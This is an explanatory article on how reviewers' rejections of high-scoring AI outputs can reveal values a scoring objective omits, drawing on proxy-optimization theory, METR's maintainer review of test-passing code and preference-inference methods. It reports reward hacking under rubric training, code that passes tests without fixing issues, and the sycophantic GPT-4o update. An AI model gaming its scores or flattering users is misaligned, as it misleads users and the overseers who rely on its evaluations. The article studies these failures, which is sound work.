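# Finding omitted values in reviewers' explanations for rejecting high-scoring AI outputs

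## What an objective scores, and what a rejection can reveal

Developers of AI systems usually use a number to measure how good an output is. The rule, formula or trained model that assigns this number is the system's objective. Developers use it to train a model, to pick the best of several candidate answers and to compare versions of a system. An objective measures a limited set of qualities, such as accuracy, and each of these is called a scored dimension.

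People sometimes reject an output that has a very high score. They may have noticed an omitted value, which is something good or bad about outputs that people care about but no scored dimension measures. If so, they may name it in their explanation, and developers can try to turn it into a new scored dimension. But rejections have other causes too, and people are not always right about why they rejected something.

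### How outputs get scores

One common method starts from choices. A reviewer sees two answers to the same question and picks one, and the record of that pick is a preference label. Developers collect many labels and use them to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score, so that the chosen answers tend to score above the ones passed over. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out as follows, with r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the two answers:

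P(reviewer prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The model assumes that only the difference between scores matters, so adding five points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. It also assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C. Real preferences violate both assumptions.

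A reward model can be trained without anyone specifying which qualities it should measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model's score represents whatever aspects of the outputs the reviewers were responding to. An omitted value is hard to spot because there is no list of measured qualities to check.

The other method is to write the list of criteria as a rubric. A grader, often another language model, checks an output against the criteria, which often carry weights. *WHBench* (2026), a test of AI answers on women's health, has 23 criteria in eight categories, including clinical accuracy, completeness and communication quality, with points that reflect clinical severity. The simplest way to get one number from a rubric is a weighted sum, in which the score on each criterion is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement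 Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives this as the basic form of the reward.

### A running example

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for people who have just received a worrying medical test result. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 10 on three dimensions, and the objective is

score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × completeness + 0.2 × clarity

An answer with 10 for accuracy, 8 for completeness and 8 for clarity scores 9.0. So does an answer with 8, 10 and 10, although it gets more of the medicine wrong. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that summing points can give the same reward to quite different patterns of met criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model in training can exploit this by missing a critical criterion and making up the lost points on easier ones.

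Suppose reviewers reject some of the highest-scoring answers. One of these went to a man whose prostate test came back high. It explains the result correctly and clearly, lists a repeat test, a scan and a biopsy as the options, and then tells him to book the biopsy this week. Its overall score is 9.5, from 10 for accuracy, 9 for completeness and 9 for clarity. Several reviewers reject it, writing that it "decides for the patient".

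The set-up resembles real ones. Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, scored answers about Korean health checkups on seven weighted modules: numerical accuracy, computational correctness, grounding in evidence, medical safety, consistency, usefulness, and the handling of questions with several parts. None of the seven is specifically about the patient's say in the decision, though a judge could perhaps count it under usefulness. The complaint is also realistic. In the health conversations that *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) examines, language models typically recommended steps rather than commanding them, but they rarely involved the user in the decision. Patients in *More than Decision Support* (2026) used language models to take a more active part in decisions with their doctors.

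### Why optimization can drive down what is not scored

Leaving a quality out of the objective does no harm by itself. A chatbot might still leave decisions to patients because it learned from the writing of doctors who did. Harm occurs when developers push the score up and the unscored quality competes with the scored ones for something limited, such as the length of the answer or the reader's attention.

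*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. A state of the world consists of L attributes, and a person's utility rises whenever any one of them rises. Because resources are limited, a cost function that also rises with every attribute rules out states where its value exceeds a limit. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI system receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

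Their first result is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. To see why, suppose the process has settled with some unscored attribute still above its floor. Every attribute uses resources, so lowering this one slightly frees some, which the system can use to raise a scored attribute. The new state is within the resource limit and has a higher proxy value, so the process had not settled.

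In the running example, suppose there is a limit of 200 words and a strong answer uses 30 of them to ask the man whether certainty matters more to him than avoiding a procedure. Those words add nothing to accuracy, completeness or clarity. Replacing them with a note about a rare side effect of biopsies would raise completeness a little. Replacements like this can keep raising the score until none of the question is left, unless the answer already has 10 on all three dimensions.

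An attribute at its floor is not always disastrous, and the second theorem gives the condition under which it is. Consider the set of all feasible states with at least a given level of utility. Optimizing the proxy is guaranteed to eventually push utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an unscored attribute is low enough, if and only if this set is compact for every level of utility. Compact here means, loosely, that going far enough in any direction makes the state either infeasible or undesirable.

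Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the pattern with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 of each and a utility of 20. If the designers score only revenue and engagement, and optimization reduces the other two to zero, the scored attributes reach about 7.1 each and utility is about 14.1. In the simulation, utility first rose, then levelled off and fell, and the eventual loss occurred whichever two attributes the proxy included. Because utility rises at first, designers may not notice a problem for some time.

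Neth's analysis in *Against Proxy Optimization* suggests that less of this carries over to scores from 0 to 10 than one might think. The second theorem requires features to have low minimum values, but an answer cannot score below 0 on respect for the patient's choice. Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, that cannot fall below zero, a constraint of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility x + y, and a proxy that counts only x. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. True utility then falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started at 3 and 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, for someone who started at 2 and 2. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, including any judgment on a 0-to-10 scale.

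Neth proposes a condition that fits such scales better: some unscored feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. When this condition holds, maximizing the proxy leads to a worse state than the starting one. If no gain in the chatbot's accuracy, completeness and clarity could make up for answers that give the patient no say, then leaving the patient's say out of the score will eventually do net harm.

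Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion from a related model, in which a system divides a fixed amount of effort among dimensions of quality. They assume the system partly learns what its designers actually want, so that only a share λ of its behavior follows the scores. An unscored dimension then keeps 1 − λ of its true weight. If λ is one half, respect for the patient's choice counts half as much as it should, and the system puts too little effort into it, though not necessarily none. The idea comes from economics, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones an employer can measure.

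Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found experimental evidence of the same tendency in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on medical questions with rubric scores as the reward, then had three much stronger models compare it with the original. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. Because the judges were AI models, the experiment does not directly show what people would reject. The rubrics also did cover some of the qualities that declined. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer meets by containing something, but 8.6% went to checks on correctness and unwanted content.

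A quality's absence from high-scoring outputs doesn't alone show that the objective omits it, because the highest-scoring outputs can lack a quality that the objective rewards. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that reward every attribute people care about and err only in how they trade one against another. Its example is a restaurant system whose proxy rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some such proxies, the highest-scoring plan serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely. The paper proves that harmful proxies like these exist under certain conditions, but it doesn't estimate how often training would produce one.

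Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that in most known cases the damage is mild and a change to the objective repairs it, but they do not say the same of very capable systems with fixed objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model, under further assumptions, a person can secure steady improvement by repeatedly updating the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. Neth objects that this requires measuring the things that were too hard to measure in the first place, and more modestly suggests watching for signs that matters are getting worse, stopping, and building a better proxy. A reviewer's rejection of an answer that scored 9.5 is one such sign, and the explanation may hint at how to build the better proxy.

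### Rival explanations of a rejection

The hint could be misleading, because a reviewer's comment that the prostate answer "decides for the patient" has at least six possible explanations.

- The reviewer has found an omitted value. People care that the choice stays with the patient, and no scored dimension measures it.
- The objective needs reweighting, a change in how much each scored dimension counts, with no new dimension. Say the reviewer prefers another answer with 9 for accuracy, 8 for completeness and 10 for clarity, which scores 8.9 against 9.5. Under weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 that answer would win by 9.4 to 9.2, so a reviewer who merely prizes clarity could make the same choice (an exact test can show whether any set of weights would reproduce a reviewer's choices).
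- The grader has measured a scored dimension badly. Perhaps the answer never says how long the man can safely wait, and deserved 5 for completeness instead of 9. In the medical training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak grader gave credit for many criteria that all three stronger judges rejected. Such cases grew from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria as training went on, whereas with a better grader they stayed between 15% and 21%.
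- It is an idiosyncrasy, a preference that drives this reviewer's choices and that few others share. Some people bristle at any sentence in the imperative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree about the same pair of answers.
- It is a rationalization, a reason produced after the choice that did not drive it. The reviewer found the answer cold, or too long, and when the form asked for a reason, patient autonomy sounded respectable.
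- The reviewer made a plain error, such as misreading the answer or misjudging the medicine. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fatigue and ambiguity among the things that preference labels reflect, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Developers can measure how often reviewers slip.

One rejection can have several of these causes, and misdiagnosing it can lead to the wrong fix. If the completeness score was careless, adding a new dimension to the objective leaves the careless scoring in place. If the rejection reflected one reviewer's taste, adding one means every patient gets answers shaped by that taste, including patients who would much rather be told what to do.

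### From a rejection to a new dimension

Developers pick outputs with high scores and ask reviewers to accept or reject each one and explain why. Analysts break each explanation into stated reasons, each a single distinct claim. They group similar reasons into candidate dimensions, which are proposed new qualities, such as "leaves the decision to the patient", that nobody has tested yet. Candidates can also come from an algorithm that infers principles from choices alone, or from a language model's critiques, which are its own assessments of an output's strengths and faults. A principle is a plain-language sentence about what makes one output better than another, and a constitution is a list of principles meant to guide or explain judgments. Analysts then test the candidates. In a counterfactual edit, someone rewrites the rejected answer so that it offers the biopsy as one choice among three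 and changes nothing else. If reviewers now accept it, the stated reason probably did drive the rejection. Analysts also check whether new weights on the old dimensions would have been enough, and whether other reviewers share the preference. Developers add a candidate that passes to the objective, perhaps as a fourth dimension with its own weight, and check whether people reject fewer of the answers that now score highest.

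## Selecting high-scoring outputs for review and measuring reviewer error

Reviewers can read only a small share of a system's outputs, so developers must choose which to show them. High-scoring outputs are the natural choice because optimization makes a system produce more of them, so any fault they share is likely to spread. A reviewer who rejects one is also disagreeing with the objective. But the highest-scoring outputs are a biased sample, because selecting for high scores also selects outputs that the objective overrates.

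### Why the top scores are too high

Suppose the chatbot's answers have true values of 6, 7 and 8, all equally common. The score is the true value plus an error of −1, 0 or +1, also equally common and unrelated to the value. That makes nine equally likely combinations, with an average error of zero. Only three of them score 8 or more:

| True value | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1 | 9 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |
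| 7 | +1 | 8 |

These three answers have an average score of 8.33 and an average value of 7.67. Their average error is +0.67, even though the grader does not overrate answers in general.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart, and gives "the optimizer's curse" as its more common name. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has an approximate formula for its size when the error is independent of the value:

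expected value = average value + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true values, a measure of how widely they spread, and E is the variance of the errors. In the example, V and E are equal, so an answer's expected true value is halfway between its score and the average of 7. For an answer that scored 9, the expected true value is 8.

A cut-off can make the overstatement worse when most candidates are bad. Suppose a developer tries changes that each make answers one point worse, measures their effects with a random error whose standard deviation is one point, and keeps any change that seems to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that the kept changes have an average error of about 1.53 points, so on average they seem to improve answers by about half a point when they actually make them one point worse.

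"Error" here means any difference between an answer's score and how good the answer actually is. Some of it comes from the grader's random slips. Some may come from an omitted value, such as giving the patient a say, because an answer that neglects it scores too high every time. Developers can partly separate the two by having the grader score the selected answers again. Scores raised by random slips will tend to fall, because the slips probably won't recur. An answer that benefits from an omitted value will keep its high score, but so will one whose accuracy the grader consistently misjudges.

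*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true reward could fall as the score rose. Independent random error alone would not cause this, because higher-scoring outputs would still be better on average, though by less than their scores suggest. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a worse output can get a higher score. A system produces three outputs, with true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, whose values are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The resulting scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable output scores highest.

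That output makes up 2% of what the system normally produces. A random sample of 50 would miss it more than a third of the time, but a reviewer who starts at the top of the ranking would see it first.

Reviewing only the highest-scoring outputs isn't enough, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a case with five possible outputs in which a developer draws several and keeps the one with the highest score. As the number of draws increases, average true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, because the draws become more likely to include a rare bad output with a very high score. Reviewing outputs at several levels of the ranking would reveal such a turning point. Finding one wouldn't prove that the objective omits a value, because random error can also make the selected outputs worse when its size depends on the output's quality,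 as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) points out. For example, if a grader is erratic only on middling answers, a high enough cut-off mostly selects middling answers that scored too high by chance.

### Accepted outputs for comparison

Developers can't tell how well a complaint explains reviewers' rejections unless they also examine the answers reviewers accepted. Suppose reviewers complain that a chatbot "decides for the patient", and 15 of the 20 high-scoring answers they reject tell the patient which option to take. The complaint explains a lot if only three of 20 accepted high-scoring answers do the same, but very little if 14 do.

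METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a review by staff at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, of 15 code changes written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four of the changes passed the projects' tests. Documentation faults appeared in 75% of the changes that passed and 89% of those that failed, and formatting faults in 75% and 73%. These similar rates suggest the tests weren't measuring documentation or formatting, though the sample is tiny. None of the 15 changes was good enough to use as it stood, so there were no accepted changes to show which faults reviewers would have tolerated.

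Accepting and rejecting should also take the same amount of work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Asking for an explanation only for rejections could have the same effect, so developers should ask for one for acceptances too.

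### Hiding the score and the source

A reviewer who knows that an answer scored 9.5 may look for reasons to agree. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in quotes from community conversations, and showed some of them labels that a language model had suggested. People often adopted the suggestions, which raised the model's measured performance when the researchers used the participants' labels to evaluate it. The experiment used suggested labels, not scores, but a visible score could influence reviewers in the same way and hide the disagreements that developers are looking for.

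Reviewers who know the source of an output can reject it for reasons unrelated to the output itself. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judging literary style favored passages labeled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points. Programmers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, code revisions that had passed automatic checks. For revisions that reorganize code without changing what it does, 146 were less willing when an AI had written the revision and 21 were more willing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes open-source developers rejecting contributions on principle or because one "looks AI to me", but most often without comment.

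Labels don't always change reviewers' ratings. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference, perhaps because nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, but a junior job title lowered their ratings of the code's quality, readability and security. Developers can't easily predict which labels will sway their reviewers, so it is safer to remove them all.

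### METR's study of code that passed its tests

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a study published in March 2026 by Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR, took several of these precautions. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and a maintainer is someone who decides whether to merge it into the project. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A program scores each proposed fix by running tests on it, so the objective has essentially one dimension, whether the code works.

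METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones, covering 95 of the benchmark's issues. For each change they decided whether to accept it or request changes, and explained the decision in their own words. When they turned a change down, they also picked one of three preset reasons:

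- core functionality, meaning that the change doesn't fix the issue or has bugs
- breaks other code
- code quality, which covers verbose code and failure to follow the project's standards

METR didn't tell maintainers which changes came from an AI, though they may have guessed from the style of the code. It did tell them the changes had passed automatic tests. This could have made them more lenient overall, but it gave them no reason to prefer one passing change to another. Maintainers also had to ignore missing tests, a common fault in METR's earlier study, because nobody had asked the AI systems to write any.

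The main analysis treated any AI-written change that failed the tests as one maintainers would have rejected. A small check supported this assumption. Maintainers looked at failing changes for 27 issues, and the tests had wrongly failed a valid change in only one of them.

On average, the AI systems' solve rate was 24.2 percentage points higher according to the tests than according to the maintainers. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Both figures are adjusted for reviewer error. Without that adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

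### How the 68% baseline works

METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes, all of which the projects had previously merged. Some of their rejections of AI-written changes must therefore also reflect strictness, chance or differences of opinion.

METR adjusts for this by dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores stay the same because all the human changes passed the tests.

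The reasoning becomes clearer with some notation. Let g be the share of changes that are truly good enough and a the share that maintainers accept. If they accept good changes 68% of the time and bad changes with probability b, then

a = 0.68 × g + b × (1 − g)

If maintainers accept no bad changes, b is zero and g is a divided by 0.68, which is METR's adjustment. With an acceptance rate of 34%, that adjustment implies that 50% of the changes were good enough. If maintainers accept 10% of bad changes, the figure is only about 41%. Reviewers do accept bad changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 AI-written changes that projects had merged because they were supposed to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the promised gain, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse.

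The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The baseline would also be too high if maintainers recognized fixes that their projects had already merged, and too low if standards had risen since then.

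Many of the rejected human changes were probably close to acceptable. Maintainers also rated each change's progress towards being ready to merge, and they gave about 85% of the human changes a rating of 80% or more. When METR counted any change with that rating as a success, the AI systems' scores were still roughly half their scores on the automatic tests. Maintainers' fussiness about final details therefore doesn't fully explain the gap.

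The adjustment corrects the overall rate but can't show which rejections were mistakes. A team looking for omitted values should also compare the reasons reviewers give for rejecting AI changes and human changes. If reviewers cite code quality equally often for both, the complaint reflects the reviewers more than the AI's code. For the chatbot, developers could mix in answers that a panel of doctors and patients had already approved, to see how often reviewers reject good answers. They could also add answers with a planted fault to see how often reviewers accept bad ones.

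### Which rejections point to an omitted value

Rejections for code quality are the best place to look for omitted values. Code can pass every test and still be verbose, hard to read or unlike the rest of the project, because running it doesn't reveal these problems. But "code quality" is too broad to be a new scored dimension, so developers would need the maintainers' written comments to find out what to measure.

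A rejection for core functionality means that a change passed the tests without fixing the issue. The tests were supposed to check whether it did, so the objective measures a scored dimension badly, and the remedy is better tests. The same is true of most changes that break other code, since a wider set of tests could detect the breakage. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, stresses that many rejections were for functional faults and not for style. Counting every rejection as evidence of an omitted value would therefore exaggerate how much the tests leave out.

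Counting only the code-quality rejections instead understates how many changes had quality problems, because METR sorted each rejected change by its primary reason. A change that didn't work and was also badly written could count only as a functional failure. In METR's earlier study, all 15 changes had at least three kinds of fault.

The mix of reasons for rejection also depends on the model. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more functional faults among those that passed. Maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's changes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures involved only code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

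All five models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so the 24-point gap doesn't describe the systems of late 2026. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading model at each date. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, listed no repeat of the study with newer models.

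The closest follow-up is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026 by Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent. Lu, Pan and colleagues worked with more than 20 maintainers to turn their standards for merging code into rubrics for 150 tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. These are weighted rubric scores, not decisions by maintainers reviewing code blind, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's figures.

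One FrontierCode task shows what a test of behavior can miss. The task is to make a single function handle every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The result looks the same to a user, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. The rubric treats this as grounds for rejecting Claude's code.

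### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, despite a warning from its reviewers. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the decision.

Before OpenAI released the update, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The company had to weigh the testers' vague concerns against the positive results, and it launched the update.

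By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It said the launch had been the wrong decision and that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

The pre-release evaluations had omitted a value, but the fault in the training objective may have been a harmful change in how rewards were weighted rather than a quality nobody had ever scored. OpenAI says its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the update weakened this signal's influence, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the days after the release, similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

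OpenAI also promised to block launches based on qualitative warnings, even when the metrics look good. How well that policy works will depend partly on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that would have turned out fine. METR used 47 human-written changes to measure how often this kind of false alarm occurs for code, but OpenAI's account includes no such figure for its testers.

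## Inferring principles from choices alone

Reviewers' choices are informative even without stated reasons. Suppose the company behind the medical chatbot has several hundred pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same question and a label shows which one was preferred. If reviewers keep passing over the answer that tells the patient what to do, searching the pairs could reveal that pattern. Many developers already have labels like these, and because reviewers gave no reasons, developers don't have to worry about rationalization. Developers who only have rejections can create pairs by matching each rejected high-scoring answer with an accepted answer to the same question.

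One way to search for the principles behind the choices is to have a language model propose candidates and then test them. Another is to identify how the answers differ and then check which differences predict the choices.

### Inverse Constitutional AI, step by step

In constitutional AI, developers write a constitution and a language model uses it to judge outputs. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments instead and look for a constitution that would reproduce them. Their formal aim is to find the constitution c that maximizes

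agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the choices people made, and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The constitution can have at most n principles. Without that limit, a long enough list could fit the data by covering each pair separately.

The method has five steps.

1. Propose principles. A language model sees one pair and the reviewer's choice, and suggests principles that would explain it. For the prostate answer it might suggest "select the response that leaves the decision to the patient", or "select the shorter response".
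2. Cluster them. Because the model sees each pair separately, it proposes nearly the same principle many times. An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and a standard algorithm sorts the lists into groups.
3. Remove duplicates. The method keeps one principle from each group, at random.
4. Test. For every pair, a language model decides whether a principle favors the first answer, favors the second or isn't relevant. The method compares these verdicts with the reviewers' choices.
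5. Filter. The method drops any principle that is relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

Suppose the company has 200 labeled pairs. The principle about leaving the decision to the patient is relevant to 50 of them and matches the reviewer's choice in 40, so its net count is 40 − 10 = 30. "Select the more detailed response" is relevant to 180 pairs and matches the choice in 108, for a net count of 108 − 72 = 36. It ranks higher, although it is right only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the other principle. A principle about warning pregnant patients would be dropped if only 15 pairs involved pregnancy, however well it predicted those 15 choices. The filter removes principles that match a few choices by chance, but it can also remove values that matter a great deal in a few conversations.

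Testing and filtering still contribute most to the results. When Findeis and colleagues removed both steps, results got worse on all four datasets. Removing the deduplication steps made results worse on two datasets and better on two. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, later revised the proposing and clustering steps and got principles that were more accurate and generalized better.

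### How well the inferred constitutions predict choices

Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on 30 artificial pairs generated from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The inferred principles often closely matched the rules.

They then tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four people had each judged. The method learned from 65 pairs and predicted the choices in 65 others. On the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as with a plain instruction to pick the better answer. The researchers also reversed every label, so that the answer people had liked less counted as preferred. GPT-4o then matched 27% of the labels with the plain instruction and 66% with a constitution inferred from other reversed labels.

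The reversed labels are the stronger evidence, because the constitution had to make the model choose differently than it would have otherwise. A model that already tends to choose as most people do can reproduce their choices whatever its constitution contains. Language models learn from a lot of text about letting patients decide, so a high match rate on the chatbot's answers wouldn't show that the constitution included that value.

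The method can also find preferences that no developer would deliberately write into an objective. Findeis and colleagues tested some suspicious principles on about 13,000 pairs of responses, mostly from two sources. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. PRISM records the choices of 1,396 people from diverse backgrounds who talked with 21 models, often about controversial subjects. Selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. Selecting the response that emphasizes neutrality over information matched 58% in PRISM but only 41% on Chatbot Arena, where voters tended to choose the other answer.

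### The same principles, applied differently

A constitution doesn't settle what to do when its principles conflict. Suppose one answer leaves the decision to the patient, while the other is more detailed and better organized. If one principle favors the first answer and two favor the second, a majority vote picks the second. A rule that follows the applicable principle with the best record might pick the first. A language model that reads the list could pick either, and nobody would know how it weighed the principles.

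Clifford, Amir and colleagues studied this problem in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (June 2026) by splitting the process into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles. An annotator, here a model rather than a person, decides whether each principle applies to a pair of answers and which answer it favors. An executor combines these verdicts into one prediction of the reviewer's choice.

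They also defined two measures for a single principle. Coverage is the share of pairs to which the principle applies. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the principle favors the answer the reviewer chose, whether or not that answer is medically correct. In the example of 200 pairs, the principle about the patient's decision has 25% coverage and 80% accuracy.

The researchers ran Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six language models. They built constitutions of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs. On new pairs, a language model and a majority vote using the same principles made the same prediction 73.4% of the time. Two methods with the same success rates but unrelated errors would agree about 53% of the time. Sharing a constitution therefore probably increases agreement,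 but more than a quarter of the predictions still depended on which method applied the principles.

The language model matched 64.5% of people's choices and the majority vote matched 60.7%, but the constitution may not account for the difference. Clifford and colleagues point out that a language model can fill gaps in the constitution with its own criteria and preferences, which improves its predictions but makes the constitution a worse explanation of them.

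They also tried to learn from the choices how to combine the principles. A decision tree, which asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, did worst, at 58.0%, partly because trees are bad at counting. A tree needs at least 16,384 endpoints to exactly reproduce a majority vote among 29 principles. A large collection of small trees reached 61.3%, about the same as the majority vote.

Some of the principles were too narrow to be useful. In one run on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs and had an accuracy of 100%. At least half of the 30 principles applied to none of the 128 new pairs, and average accuracy on those pairs was 59%. ICAI's usual 10% cut-off would have removed most of these principles, but also real values that rarely come up.

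### What ICAI+ improved

Clifford and colleagues proposed a refinement, ICAI+, that changes only how the discoverer works. The discoverer tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labeled pairs and discards it early if it almost never applies or if its accuracy is too low, usually below 55%. If accuracy is middling, usually between 55% and 65%, the discoverer rewrites the principle using pairs where it succeeded and pairs where it failed. Many of the resulting principles contain exceptions, such as one that favors concrete specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

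| Average on new pairs | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model matches people's choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches people's choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Language model and majority vote agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two annotator models agree on which answer a principle favors | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Two annotator models agree on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |

The majority vote became almost as accurate as the language model, so developers who want an executor they can inspect no longer have to give up much accuracy. But the language model improved by only one point, well within the margin of error, even though the individual principles had become broader and somewhat more accurate. The coverage and accuracy of individual principles are therefore poor guides to how well a whole constitution will work, because several accurate principles may duplicate one another.

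ICAI+ did little to improve agreement between annotator models. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favored. A single model agreed with itself 81% of the time when rerun. Most of the disagreement would therefore occur even with the same model, and switching models adds about eight percentage points. Some of that increase comes from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models. Without it, average agreement between models on the ICAI principles rises to about 75%. All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models might agree more.

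This kind of disagreement matters when a principle becomes a scored dimension. If one model generates the principle "leaves the decision to the patient" and a different model grades answers on it, the new score may not measure what reviewers were responding to.

### Finding the differences first

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts with the answers alone and brings in the choices only at the end. It doesn't ask a language model to guess why someone made a choice.

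First, an embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives a third list that represents how the answers differ, but people can't read it. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few items in a fixed set of 32, which they call features. A typical pair uses about four. A feature has a positive value if the first answer shows more of some quality, and a negative value if the second does.

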